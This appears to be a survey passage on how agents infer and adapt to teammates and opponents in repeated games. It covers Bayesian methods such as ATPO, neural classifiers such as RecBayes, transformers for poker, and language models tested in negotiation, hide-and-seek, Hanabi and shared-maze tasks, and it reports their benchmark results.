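In repeated games, an agent can also discourage exploitation by punishing it. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents an algorithm that searches among strategies, each suited to one class of opponent. If the algorithm finds evidence that the other player is exploiting it, it switches to a policy that enforces a fair payoff. The threat of punishment works only if enough rounds remain and the agent can recognise exploitation. In a single hunt, a predator that rarely sees its partner can't easily tell whether the partner is shirking or has lost sight of the prey.

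## Neural networks trained to recognise and answer types

A belief update applies a fixed rule to changing numbers, so a neural network can carry one out without any change to its weights. A recurrent network does this with its memory m, which it revises at every step by the same learned function f:

mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The agent's next action depends on its memory, mₜ. For the two types that go left 80 and 20 percent of the time, a single number is enough memory. If m is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the left-leaning type, each left move adds ln 4, or about 1.39, and each right move subtracts the same amount. If the agent gets more reward in training when it tells the two types apart, training can find a function that approximates this update without anyone programming it, even in games where an exact update would have to track too many histories to be feasible.

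The designer no longer needs a formula for each type, but does need many practice games with each. The methods the agent can use depend on what it can observe in those games and later during play.

### What the methods need to observe

Research on ad hoc teamwork has gradually reduced the information an agent needs about its teammates. Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025), in *RecBayes*, compare the main methods in this respect:

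| Method | What it needs before play | What it observes during play |
|---|---|---|
| PLASTIC | States and teammates' actions | States and teammates' actions |
| BOPA | A model of each team and task | States |
| PO-GPL | Teammates' actions and part of the state | Teammates' actions and part of the state |
| ODITS | States and teammates' actions | Its own observations and rewards |
| ATPO | A model of each team and task | Its own observations |
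| RecBayes | Its own observations and rewards from games with each team | Its own observations |

PLASTIC, by Barrett and colleagues, keeps a library of past teams. One version stores a model of how each team acts and a policy that the agent learned for playing with it. During play, the agent follows the policy for the team that seems most likely. Ribeiro (2025), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in Realistic Environments*, gives its update, which is a softened form of Bayes' rule:

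p(k) ← β · p(k) · [ 1 − η · (1 − πₖ(a | s)) ]

Here πₖ(a | s) is the probability that team k would take the observed actions a in state s, and η is above 0 and at most 1. If η is 1, the update is Bayes' rule. If η is 0.5, a left move multiplies the belief in the left-leaning type by 0.9 and the belief in the right-leaning type by 0.6, so the odds in favour of the left-leaning type rise by a factor of 1.5 instead of 4. With the same η, an action that a team would never take halves the belief in that team instead of ruling it out.

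BOPA does not use the teammates' actions. It scores each possible team by how well that team's model predicts the next state, which works as long as different actions have visibly different results.

*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) uses PO-GPL to address teams whose members may come and go while the agent sees only part of the state. It compares particle filters with autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress their input into a short summary and reconstruct information from it. The particle filters tracked out-of-sight teammates much better, but the autoencoders represented the state and the teammates' actions more accurately. The autoencoders also earned significantly more reward and coped better with new teammates and different team sizes, which suggests that knowing what the team was doing helped more than knowing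 that an unseen teammate existed.

*Online Ad Hoc Teamwork Under Partial Observability* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ODITS, in which one network compresses the full state and the teammates' actions into a short description of the situation. A second network receives only what the agent will have during play (its latest two observations, last action and last reward) and learns to produce a description that carries the same information. After training, the agent plays without the first network. The description sets the weights of the last layers of the agent's policy, so those weights change from step to step while the trained network that generates them stays fixed.

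ODITS describes teammates with continuous values instead of a list of types, so a new teammate can fall between those it trained with. Ribeiro and colleagues object that a fully visible training environment may not be available, and that relying on one defeats much of the purpose of ad hoc teamwork under partial observability. The objection matters more for a robot that learns by working with people than for an agent that trains in a simulator, where the designer can usually access the full state.

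### ATPO's belief over a library of models

In *Making Friends in the Dark*, Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues present the published version of ATPO, the method used in the pursuit test with three hand-written partners in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*. ATPO is not a neural network, but it specifies exactly what a network in its place has to learn.

The agent has a library of K POMDPs, each of which describes one combination of a team and a task. The teammates' behaviour is part of the model's transition probabilities:

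Pₖ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_aⱼ πₖ(aⱼ | s) · Tₖ(s, a, aⱼ, s′)

For each model, the agent keeps a belief bₖ over the states, as if that model were certainly correct. It also keeps a probability p(k) that the model is correct. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it does the following:

1. For each model, compute the probability of the observation: Lₖ = Σₛ Σ_s′ bₖ(s) · Pₖ(s′ | s, a) · Oₖ(o | s′, a), where Oₖ is the model's observation function.
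2. Update the belief over states within each model: bₖ(s′) ← Σₛ bₖ(s) · Pₖ(s′ | s, a) · Oₖ(o | s′, a) / Lₖ.
3. Update the probability of each model: p(k) ← p(k) · Lₖ / Σⱼ p(j) · Lⱼ.

The agent never needs to know what its teammates did, because the first step averages over all their possible actions.

The agent keeps one probability for each state under each model of its teammates, which is far fewer than a belief over triples of state, type and history would need. In one pursuit game with 626 states and eight models, it tracks only 5,008 probabilities, however long the game lasts. The method can leave out history because it assumes that teammates choose their actions from the current state alone, which excludes types that respond to their own history.

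To choose an action, ATPO combines the solutions of all the POMDPs, which it has computed before play:

π(a | h) = Σₖ p(k) · πₖ*(a | bₖ)

where πₖ* is the solution of model k. If the first solution goes left and the second goes right, an agent with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 goes left three times out of four. Drawing an action from this mixture is the same as drawing a model at random and taking its best action, so ATPO amounts to Thompson sampling with a new draw at every step. It therefore also gives no value to finding out which model is correct, and in the hunt with one prey on each side, it could waver between left and right until it had evidence.

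Ribeiro and colleagues tested ATPO on 70 POMDPs from 11 sets of problems, with 32 trials per set. They compared it with an agent that knew the correct model and with one that followed a randomly chosen solution at each step. These are five of the 11 results, in average total reward:

| Problem | What the agent doesn't know | Knows the model | ATPO | Random solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | Task | 93.4 | 86.5 | 39.9 |
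| "Pentagon" map | Task | 90.6 | 81.2 | 53.3 |
| Pursuit | Task and teammate | 84.4 | 82.7 | 35.3 |
| Pursuit | Teammate | 87.0 | 86.4 | 81.3 |
| Overcooked | Teammate | 39.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 |

Inference made a large difference when the task was unknown, but little or none when only the teammate was unknown. In Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare soup in a shared kitchen, ATPO scored slightly less than the agent that chose at random, though the results varied so much between trials that the difference means little. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ATPO can recognise tasks than that it benefits from recognising teammates.

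On average, the correct model became the most likely one after five steps. Its probability reached about 70 percent after ten steps and 90 percent after 20. On the hardest problems, it took 10 to 15 steps to become the most likely. When the library for the open grid grew from two models to 32, performance declined slightly, but the agent still closed more than 70 percent of the gap between a random agent and one that sees everything.

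The library is the main obstacle to using ATPO in larger games. Someone has to write down every transition and observation probability, and solving a single model with 4,831 states took about 12 hours on average.

### RecBayes replaces the update with a classifier

RecBayes trains a neural network to estimate the probability of each known combination of team and task, which ATPO calculates from a model. Before play, the agent practises with each combination and learns a policy for it by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that lead to more reward. It also saves its actions and observations from these games, labelled with the team and task. A recurrent network then learns to predict the label from the saved sequences. During play, this network takes in each new action and observation and returns a probability for every combination. The agent uses these probabilities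 to mix its policies, as ATPO does.

The agent never observes the full state or its teammates' actions, even in training. But training requires the identity of the team it is playing with, and the agent learns to recognise only the teams it trained with.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes in a foraging game and a hunting game, on grids of up to ten by ten cells with up to 970,200 states. The agent saw the five-by-five block of cells around itself, which allows up to 2¹²⁵ observations. A team could follow one of three strategies. Each task either specified the side from which each team member had to approach a target or let members approach from any side. The researchers tested RecBayes with an unknown team, an unknown task, and both, for each game and grid size, for a total of 12 cases.

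A score of 0 matches a random agent, a score of 1 matches the teammate that RecBayes replaced, and the paper counts anything above 0.90 as near-optimal. The version with policies from PPO, a standard learning algorithm, reached this level in 10 cases, and the version with DreamerV3, which also learns to predict its environment, reached it in 11. The scale is generous because random agents are extremely slow. The table gives the average number of steps on the larger grid for the DreamerV3 version and for an agent that used the same algorithm but knew the team and task.

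| Game and unknown part | Original teammate | Knows team and task | RecBayes | Random agent | Score of RecBayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, team | 11.5 | 15.2 | 25.9 | 230.2 | 0.93 |
| Foraging, task | 9.3 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 411.8 | 0.94 |
| Hunt, team | 42.2 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 271.1 | 1.10 |
| Hunt, task | 12.1 | 16.3 | 59.4 | 457.7 | 0.89 |

In foraging with an unknown task, RecBayes scored 0.94 but took more than three times as long as the original teammate. About half of the delay would have occurred even if it had been given the task, because its trained policies were slower than the teammate. In the hunt, the policies were good and most of the delay came from the task being unknown.

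The classifier identified the task more easily than the team, yet all three scores below 0.90 came from cases with an unknown task. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that being sure of the task matters more for performance than being sure of the team. This is plausible, since an agent that approaches from the wrong side may prevent a capture, while different team strategies often lead to the same target. Mixing the policies could make this worse, because an unsure agent may start towards one side and then turn to another.

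RecBayes's training data may also mislead the classifier. ATPO's update never treats the agent's own choice of action as evidence, because the agent chooses without knowing which model is correct. In the RecBayes training data, the agent follows a policy suited to the labelled team and task, so its actions help reveal the label. Suppose its policy for the first task goes left 90 percent of the time and its policy for the second only 10 percent. A classifier trained on these games can treat each left move by the agent as multiplying the odds of the first task by nine. During play, an unsure agent that happens to go left would then become more confident in the first task, even though its choice is not evidence for it. The effect can't have been overwhelming, since the classifier eventually identified all the teams and tasks correctly, but it could slow down the early steps, when the agent is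 least sure. Training the classifier on games in which the agent doesn't know the label would avoid this problem.

### Memories that learn to predict the other player

RecBayes uses one network to identify the team and other networks to play. A single policy can do both if its memory contains useful information about the other player. The policy may be slow to learn what to remember from reward alone, because a reward at the end of a long game gives little indication of what the agent should have noticed at the start. Several methods therefore train the memory on an additional task.

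LIAM, which Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht introduced in 2021, uses an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a recurrent network that turns the agent's own history into a short vector. In training, the decoder tries to reconstruct the other player's observations and actions from this vector, and its errors are used to train the encoder to retain the relevant information. During play the agent uses only the encoder and the policy, so it no longer needs the other player's observations or actions. Like ODITS, LIAM needs more information in training than in play.

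*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) applies the same idea to teams in which the designer controls several members rather than one. Each controlled agent has an encoder that receives only its own observations and actions, and a decoder that predicts those of all its teammates.

MeLIBA, by Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), represents how uncertain the agent is about its teammate, which a single vector may not show. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) describes MeLIBA's network as similar to LIAM's, except that it uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder returns a probability distribution instead of a single vector. The policy receives this distribution as its belief about the teammate. Researchers call the approach Bayes-adaptive meta-learning, where "meta-learning" means that the agent practises with many players to become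 good at adapting to the next one. If training counts the reward from the whole adaptation period, the policy can learn to make an informative move early, even if that move gives up some immediate reward.

Gu and colleagues point out that such models have usually needed teammates' observations or actions as input, and become inaccurate when the agent can't see them.

### Transformers that take past games as input

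A transformer is a network that receives a whole sequence at once and learns how heavily to weigh each earlier item. It can look back at a particular hand or move when that becomes relevant, because it doesn't have to compress the past into a fixed-size memory. In-context learning means adapting to the input without changing the network's weights.

Jing and colleagues (2024) built such an agent, called TAO, in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-context Learning*. TAO trains on recorded games, first learning to represent opponents' policies and then learning to respond to them. During play, it adapts by using the opponent's recent behaviour as input. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) trains a single transformer against a wide range of generated opponents, so that it can play any role in a game and exploit whichever opponent it faces.

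In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) tested a similar agent in Leduc hold'em, where they could compute exact best responses. The transformer's input has one entry for every decision by either player and can cover about 375 hands. Each entry includes the agent's own card, the public card, the pot size and the recent actions. It also includes running counts of how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation, so the transformer doesn't have to work out these habits from scratch.

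Training starts from a network that already imitates an equilibrium strategy, and has two phases:

1. The agent plays the equilibrium strategy, with some random moves, against 50 kinds of opponent. The network learns to predict what each opponent will do.
2. The agent plays its own policy. At each decision, the network learns to choose the best response to the current opponent, combined with the equilibrium strategy if the opponent makes few mistakes.

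The weight on the equilibrium strategy in the second phase is

λ = 0.35 · max(0, 1 − ε / 0.40)

where ε is the opponent's exploitability, the amount per hand that a perfect player could win from it, in units called big blinds. An opponent that loses at least 0.40 this way gets λ = 0, so the network trains on the pure best response.

Caen and colleagues tested the agent against 12 new opponents built in the same way as those in training. On average, it earned 0.106 more per hand than the equilibrium strategy did with the same cards. These are some of the results:

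| Opponent's habit | Exploitability | Gain over the equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Raises far too often | 1.26 | +0.821 |
| Plays too many hands and raises often | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Rarely raises | 0.33 | +0.139 |
| Calls slightly too often | 0.23 | −0.171 |
| Raises slightly too rarely | 0.15 | −0.058 |
| None (equilibrium strategy) | 0 | −0.050 |

Most of the average gain comes from one opponent, the most reckless raiser. Without it, the average over the other 11 falls to 0.04. The agent lost money by adapting to four of the 12, all with an exploitability of at most 0.34. Caen and colleagues describe the agent's play as close to equilibrium safety, because it did only slightly worse than the equilibrium strategy against an equilibrium player. But that player doesn't try to deceive the agent, so the result doesn't show how much a player who baits it could win.

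### Why copying best responses resembles posterior sampling

Jing and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, TAO is equivalent to posterior sampling, which is another name for Thompson sampling. A short argument shows where this link comes from. Suppose the designer draws a type θ from the prior, lets the agent play, and labels each history h with the action that a best response to θ would take. The network gives each action a probability q(a | h), and training minimises the average of −log q over the labels. The best the network can do is match how often each label occurs after each history:

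q(a | h) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | h) · π_θ*(a | h)

where π_θ* is the best response to type θ. The posterior Pr(θ | h) appears although nobody programmed Bayes' rule, because it is simply the share of training games with history h in which the type was θ. The result is ATPO's mixture again, so an agent that draws its actions from q is doing Thompson sampling.

The argument requires enough data, a large enough network, and training games in which the agent's actions do not reveal the type. In RecBayes, the actions do reveal it. StratFormer's second phase meets this requirement because the agent plays its own policy and the best response only supplies the labels. The formula also covers only players like those in training. For a type that never came up, it gives only a mixture of answers to other types.

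Even if the network learns this mixture perfectly, it may play badly. In the earlier poker hand, with a belief of 0.6 that the opponent is a bluffer, the network would call 60 percent of the time. Folding is better by 0.2 on average, so the network would lose an average of 0.12 per hand compared with always folding. If it always chose the most probable label, it would call every time and lose 0.2. A similar effect could explain some of StratFormer's losses to opponents with mild weaknesses, who are hard to tell apart but require different responses.

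Training on rewards instead of labels doesn't have this problem. The Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected return over types drawn from the prior, and an agent with memory can be trained on that objective directly. In the poker hand it would learn to fold, and in the hunt it could learn to wait and watch its partner. Whether it finds such a policy depends on how well the training works, which no theorem guarantees.

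### When a memory learns to track its partner

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, asked whether training on reward alone is enough for an agent to learn about its partner. They trained a recurrent network, with no decoder or extra training task, to play Overcooked with partners who differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served soup. In the main version, the network could use an action to tell its partner which of the two jobs to do.

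The agent did better with unfamiliar partners than both a network without memory and a recurrent network trained with only one partner. It also tended to give each partner the job that partner could do faster. To find out what the memory contained, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the partner's speeds from the network's internal values. The probes did no better than chance at the start of an episode and became more accurate as the agent gained experience with its partner.

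When the agent trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign jobs, the probes were much less accurate, even worse than on the network trained with only one partner. Probe results can't prove that the policy uses the information, but this comparison fits the theory of the value of information. If knowing the partner's speeds would change few of the agent's decisions, training does little to make the network store them. A designer who wants an agent to recognise types therefore has to include training situations where the type affects the right action.

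The researchers also switched partners halfway through an episode, replacing one faster at preparing ingredients with one faster at serving. Soup production dropped, then recovered as the agent reassigned the jobs. About half of the training episodes had included such a switch, so the agent had in effect learned that a partner's type can change.

In another experiment, the agent could see only its own cell, its direction and what it was holding, and its partners varied in their skill at preparing ingredients. The agent delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that even an agent that sees this little models its partner. The scores alone don't establish this, because such an agent also needs memory to keep track of the kitchen,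 and practice with varied partners may teach it habits that work with almost anyone.

### Blanking the opponent model during play

Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, test more directly whether an agent uses what it infers. Two players compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. Each sees only the cells within a radius of two or five, and walls block its view. A transformer takes up to 50 of the agent's past observations and produces a map of where the opponent is probably heading. A second network uses this map, the agent's current observation, and the agent's estimates of where the food and the opponent are to choose a move.

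The program labels the map's training data after each game. It looks up which food the opponent reached and marks it as the goal of the moves that led there. This lookup uses the true state, so the method needs a full view of the game in training but not in play.

The researchers trained the agent against a greedy opponent that goes for the nearest food unless it thinks the agent is closer. They also tested it against a simple opponent that picks food at random, and against a tracker that sees everything and guards the food nearest to the agent. The baseline was the same agent without the map. Then they replaced the map with zeros during play, leaving the rest of the trained agent unchanged. On a map with seven widely spread pieces of food, the differences from the baseline were as follows:

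| Opponent | View radius | Extra food with the map | Extra food with the map blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Simple | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Simple | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The map helped against both food-seeking opponents, and in most cases the benefit disappeared when the researchers blanked the map. Against the greedy opponent, the agent relied on the map more when it could see less. When the map was blanked, the agent got 1.10 fewer pieces of food with the narrow view and 0.48 fewer with the wide one. The map brought little or no benefit against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the tracker's target depends on the agent itself, so the agent learns little by predicting it.

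These results come from agents that learned from rewards over three steps. With one-step learning, the baseline often trained badly or collapsed, while the agent with the map never did. That agent's lead against the greedy opponent with the wide view was 1.50, and 0.84 of that remained when the map was blanked. In these cases, much of the opponent model's benefit came from making training more stable, and this benefit remained when the agent could no longer use the model during play.

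On a second map, with five pieces of food close together, the agent gained almost nothing wherever the baseline trained well. Losing a race for one piece matters little if another is nearby. The advantage on the first map also shrank when both agents started with better estimates of where things were. Against the greedy opponent, it fell from 0.96 to 0.04 with the wide view, averaged over both kinds of training, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 with the narrow view.

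Each setting had only three training runs, and some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Blanking the map removes information, but it also gives the network an input that was absent from training, which can itself hurt play. That may be why the blanked agent often did worse than one that never had a map. The transformer also receives past observations, which the baseline does not, so part of the gain may come from having a memory. A baseline with the same 50 observations but no training to predict the opponent's goal would separate the effect of memory from the effect of that training.

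## Language models that adapt during play

The trained networks in the last section learned to recognise opponents by practising one game against many of them. A general-purpose language model, which is a transformer trained to continue text, can play a game it has never practised. Its weights stay fixed during play, but its prompt changes. The prompt is the text the model receives before each move, and it contains the rules and a record of the play so far.

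In the simplest design, the model only chooses its next move. In a second design, it describes the other player and predicts that player's next move before choosing its own. In a third, another language model simulates the other player, so the agent can try out several moves before making one. Stronger models have appeared since the tests described here, so each result applies only to the models tested.

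### Prediction without a type set

Unlike an agent that uses Bayes' rule, a language model has no list of types with a probability for each, unless the prompt supplies one. It can therefore respond to behaviour that no designer thought of, but nobody can look up which behaviours it accounts for or the probability it assigns to each.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that one can still treat the model as Bayesian. The record of play is the evidence, and the model's probabilities for the next move correspond to an average of each type's probabilities, weighted by the posterior. The argument assumes that the model gives some probability to everything that can happen, similar to the condition in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

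Experiments can check whether a model behaves this way. If an opponent picks each move at random with fixed probabilities, the order of its past moves carries no information, so Bayes' rule gives the same belief whether a right move comes before or after four left moves. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B and found that the models' internal representations of past play favoured the first and the most recent observations. The models' updates also drifted further from Bayes' rule as games went on.

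Good results alone don't show that a model has inferred a type. Suppose the agent wins a point by choosing the same side as its opponent and loses a point otherwise, and the opponent goes left with probability 0.55. Predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 both lead the agent to choose left, although 0.99 is far off. A prediction of 0.49 is much more accurate, but it leads to the wrong choice.

Better evidence comes from comparing the model's predictions with the opponent's true probabilities, and with a trivial rule such as always predicting 50 percent. Researchers can also hide the record of past play and measure how much worse the agent does. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) did this with a transformer trained for poker, which lost about half of its profit from exploiting opponents.

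### Rehearsing a negotiation

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent of the third kind for repeated negotiation. In one of the paper's games, a seller has a production cost of 43 and a buyer has a budget of 63. Each knows only their own number. If they agree on a price within ten turns, they divide the difference of 20 between them. Otherwise, both get nothing. They then negotiate again, with a record of the earlier rounds.

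On each of its turns, the agent does the following:

1. Review the earlier rounds, list five different strategies, such as an even split or tit-for-tat, and write an offer for each.
2. Give the record to a second language model, the opponent model. It summarises how the opponent has behaved and then plays the opponent's part.
3. For each of the five offers, simulate the rest of the negotiation between the agent's usual policy and the opponent model.
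4. Make the offer that earned the most in its simulation.

The prompt instructs the opponent model to assume the reply that is best for the agent whenever the opponent's reply is uncertain. This makes untested offers look attractive, so the agent tries them and learns how the opponent actually responds.

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the simulation's errors. If the opponent model's probability for every set of possible replies is within 0.02 of the real one at each of the opponent's next five turns, the simulated value of a plan is off by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But differences in wording also count as errors. An opponent model that correctly predicts every refusal but phrases it differently can have an error close to 1 at each turn, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

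### The link to fictitious play

The method adapts a classical learning rule called smooth fictitious play. If the opponent has chosen action b in k of the t − 1 rounds so far, the agent predicts b with probability

k / (t − 1)

It then adds a little random noise to the expected payoff of each of its actions, which makes it harder to predict, and plays the action with the highest total. Counting doesn't work in a negotiation, because people and models rarely repeat a sentence exactly, so Liu and colleagues replace the count with the opponent model. They replace the payoff calculation with simulation and add no noise, since the models' outputs already vary.

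Smooth fictitious play assumes that the opponent's current policy matches its average past behaviour, but it has a guarantee even against opponents that change. With suitable noise, the agent's expected total shortfall in reward, compared with the best single strategy in hindsight, grows no faster than √T over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

This can still be a low standard. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies plays heads for 50 rounds and then tails for 50. Every fixed strategy averages zero, so an agent can meet the guarantee while earning nothing. An agent that noticed the switch quickly could win almost every round. The comparison also ignores how the opponent would have reacted to different play. The proof covers exact counting in games with a fixed list of actions and doesn't extend to the version with language models.

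### What the rehearsals achieved

Including past play in the prompt was not enough by itself to raise rewards. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times with the full record of earlier rounds, they mostly earned about the same in the last five rounds as in the first five.

Gemini 2.5 Flash improved more over repeated rounds with opponent simulation than with the other methods tested. Liu and colleagues then tried Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 against Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two roles in each of two games. Simulation produced the largest average gain over the plain model in 11 of these 12 cases. Qwen3 gained about two and a half times as much with simulation as with the next best method when it was the buyer, but as the seller it gained hardly more than when a model judged the five offers without simulation. Each average comes from only ten runs.

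Asking the model to carry out the whole procedure in one long response worked less well in 11 of the 12 cases. More thinking didn't reliably help either, and it made Qwen3 slightly worse as a buyer.

Two further results suggest that the agent learned something about its opponent. As the record grew, the best offer in simulation more often matched the best offer against the real opponent. The method also kept working when the seller's production cost changed every round, so the agent wasn't just remembering a price.

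### Whether winning models predict their opponents

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) measures prediction directly. The game is a repeated form of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, and a match lasts 50 rounds. The seeker wins a point by choosing the hider's place and loses a point otherwise. The opponents are algorithms, so the researchers know the exact probability of each move.

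Three of these algorithms follow simple rules, such as repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. The other three form beliefs about the model. A level-0 opponent estimates how often the model picks each place, and level-1 and level-2 opponents assume that the model is a lower-level learner. The study measured the points a model won and the accuracy of both its predictions and its reports of what the opponent believed about it.

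Larger models didn't always play better. Against the level-2 opponent, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points per match as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0 and 16.1. Asking models to describe the opponent and make a prediction before each move also had mixed effects. It raised GPT-5.4's score as hider against the level-2 opponent by 9 points but lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score against the simple win-or-switch rule by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider.

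Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, training it further before the test matches on past games labelled with the best reply to the opponent's actual move. Before this training, the model lost to the level-2 opponent by an average of 13.5 points per match as seeker and 14.4 as hider. Afterwards, it won by 2.3 points as seeker and lost by 1.2 as hider. A second version, also trained to write out its prediction, improved in both roles too.

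However, the second version's predictions were still poor. Their mean squared error fell from 0.168 to 0.131, but always answering 50 percent would have given 0.052. This comparison used only six short matches and a different question format from live play, but it shows that play can improve considerably while predictions stay worse than a constant guess.

Training on the opponent's true probabilities worked much better, as long as the prompt stated the opponent's type and settings. The error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, while the constant guess had an error of 0.059. In a later set of matches, withholding the type and settings raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training that included examples without this information reduced the error, but predictions of the level-0 opponent became worse, and those of the level-2 opponent were still not clearly better than the constant guess.

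GPT-5.4 had the same difficulty. Given the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the probability of the next move to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. Without the rules, its reports of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess. When given the true beliefs, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions, compared with 36 when it used its own reports. Supplying the beliefs makes the task very easy, though, because a hider who expects the seeker on the left will usually go right.

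The record of play contained useful evidence that GPT-5.4 did not use. Given the same observations, a predictor trained on similar opponents had an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. Training had in effect given the predictor a type set and a prior, which GPT-5.4 lacked.

### Beliefs that do not reach the move

A model's internal values may also contain information that its stated belief leaves out. Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read hidden facts from these values. The facts included an opponent's strategy, its card in an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, and the identity of a secret player in a word game. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons.

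The models often failed to act on this information. Playing the best response to the decoded beliefs would have raised their payoffs in about 95 percent of games. Adding those beliefs to the prompt didn't consistently help, unlike in the test with GPT-5.4, which received the true beliefs. A designer may therefore do better to use a separate program to calculate the response to such a model's beliefs.

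*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) comes closer to a test with a declared set of opponent types. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against five kinds of opponent, with the last ten rounds in its prompt. The researchers interrupted its written reasoning after each sentence and gave it a multiple-choice question about which kind of opponent it was facing.

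Against an opponent that moved at random, the model identified the opponent's type only 26 percent of the time, little better than guessing among the five types. Yet it gave the best action an average probability of 0.87, because it tended to defect when unsure, and defection is the best response to random play.

Tit-for-tat, which copies the model's previous move, was harder to identify. Over ten rounds of mutual defection, it plays exactly like an opponent that always defects, so reasoning about those rounds could not distinguish the two. The model could tell them apart by cooperating once, since only tit-for-tat would cooperate in return. The model also made avoidable mistakes. In 94.6 percent of the tit-for-tat rounds in which its reasoning ended on the wrong type, it had reached the right one earlier and then abandoned it.

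### Poker, Werewolf and Hanabi

Larger competitions include newer models, but they mostly measure success. In *Game Arena* (2026), Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues had ten models from early 2026 play two-player Texas hold'em in series of 100 hands. The prompt contained every earlier hand of the series with both players' cards, even when a player had folded, so the models didn't have to infer what their opponent had held. GPT-5.2 won the most, 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and had a winning record against each of the other nine models.

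Total winnings reflect both adaptation and general poker skill, and the prompt told the models to play an equilibrium strategy unless they saw a weakness to exploit. Comparing early hands with late ones, or hiding the record as in *AlphaExploitem*, would help separate adaptation from general skill.

The rankings also changed from game to game. Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands at poker but came first in Werewolf, in which a few players secretly work against the rest and everyone argues about whom to vote out. Other work on such games studies inference separately from winning. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how an accusation changes a model's beliefs about both the accuser and the accused. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) uses separate tasks for working out hidden roles and for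 influencing votes.

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints to earn a team score of up to 25. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with 18 to 23 for experienced human players. When the models had to track what each player knew without help from the game program, o3's score fell by about 1.2 points, and the scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by about 3.7.

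In this harder setting, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. This is encouraging because agents trained specially for Hanabi often do much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. But the models may have learned the same human conventions from their training text, in which case they could cooperate without adapting to each other.

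### Partners that have to agree on a language

Partners who can talk may be able to agree on what to do instead of inferring it. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 models. Two agents receive the same six-by-six maze, with a different half of the cells hidden from each. They must find a route by exchanging messages and agree on every move. A score of 1 means they reached the goal.

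Most models did significantly worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves. Performance tended to drop the most for distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. In one failed conversation between two copies of Grok-3, one gave the row first and the other the column. The mismatch wasn't immediately visible because the start and goal lay on the diagonal, where both conventions give the same coordinates.

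The results of mixed pairs depended on which model spoke first. The pair of o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In one example, o3 opened by defining the coordinates and asking for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1-mini opened with a vaguer message, o3 partly copied its style and planned only the next few steps.

A single opening message from o3 could substantially improve the score, even if GPT-4.1-mini then took over. Bringing o3 in after two weaker models had talked for several turns helped less. Davidson and colleagues attribute the benefit to the shared coordinate system, which leaves the weaker model little to do except follow instructions. An agent in the two-predator hunt can't send messages, so it still has to learn from what its partner does.

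## How online inference differs from training against fixed opponents

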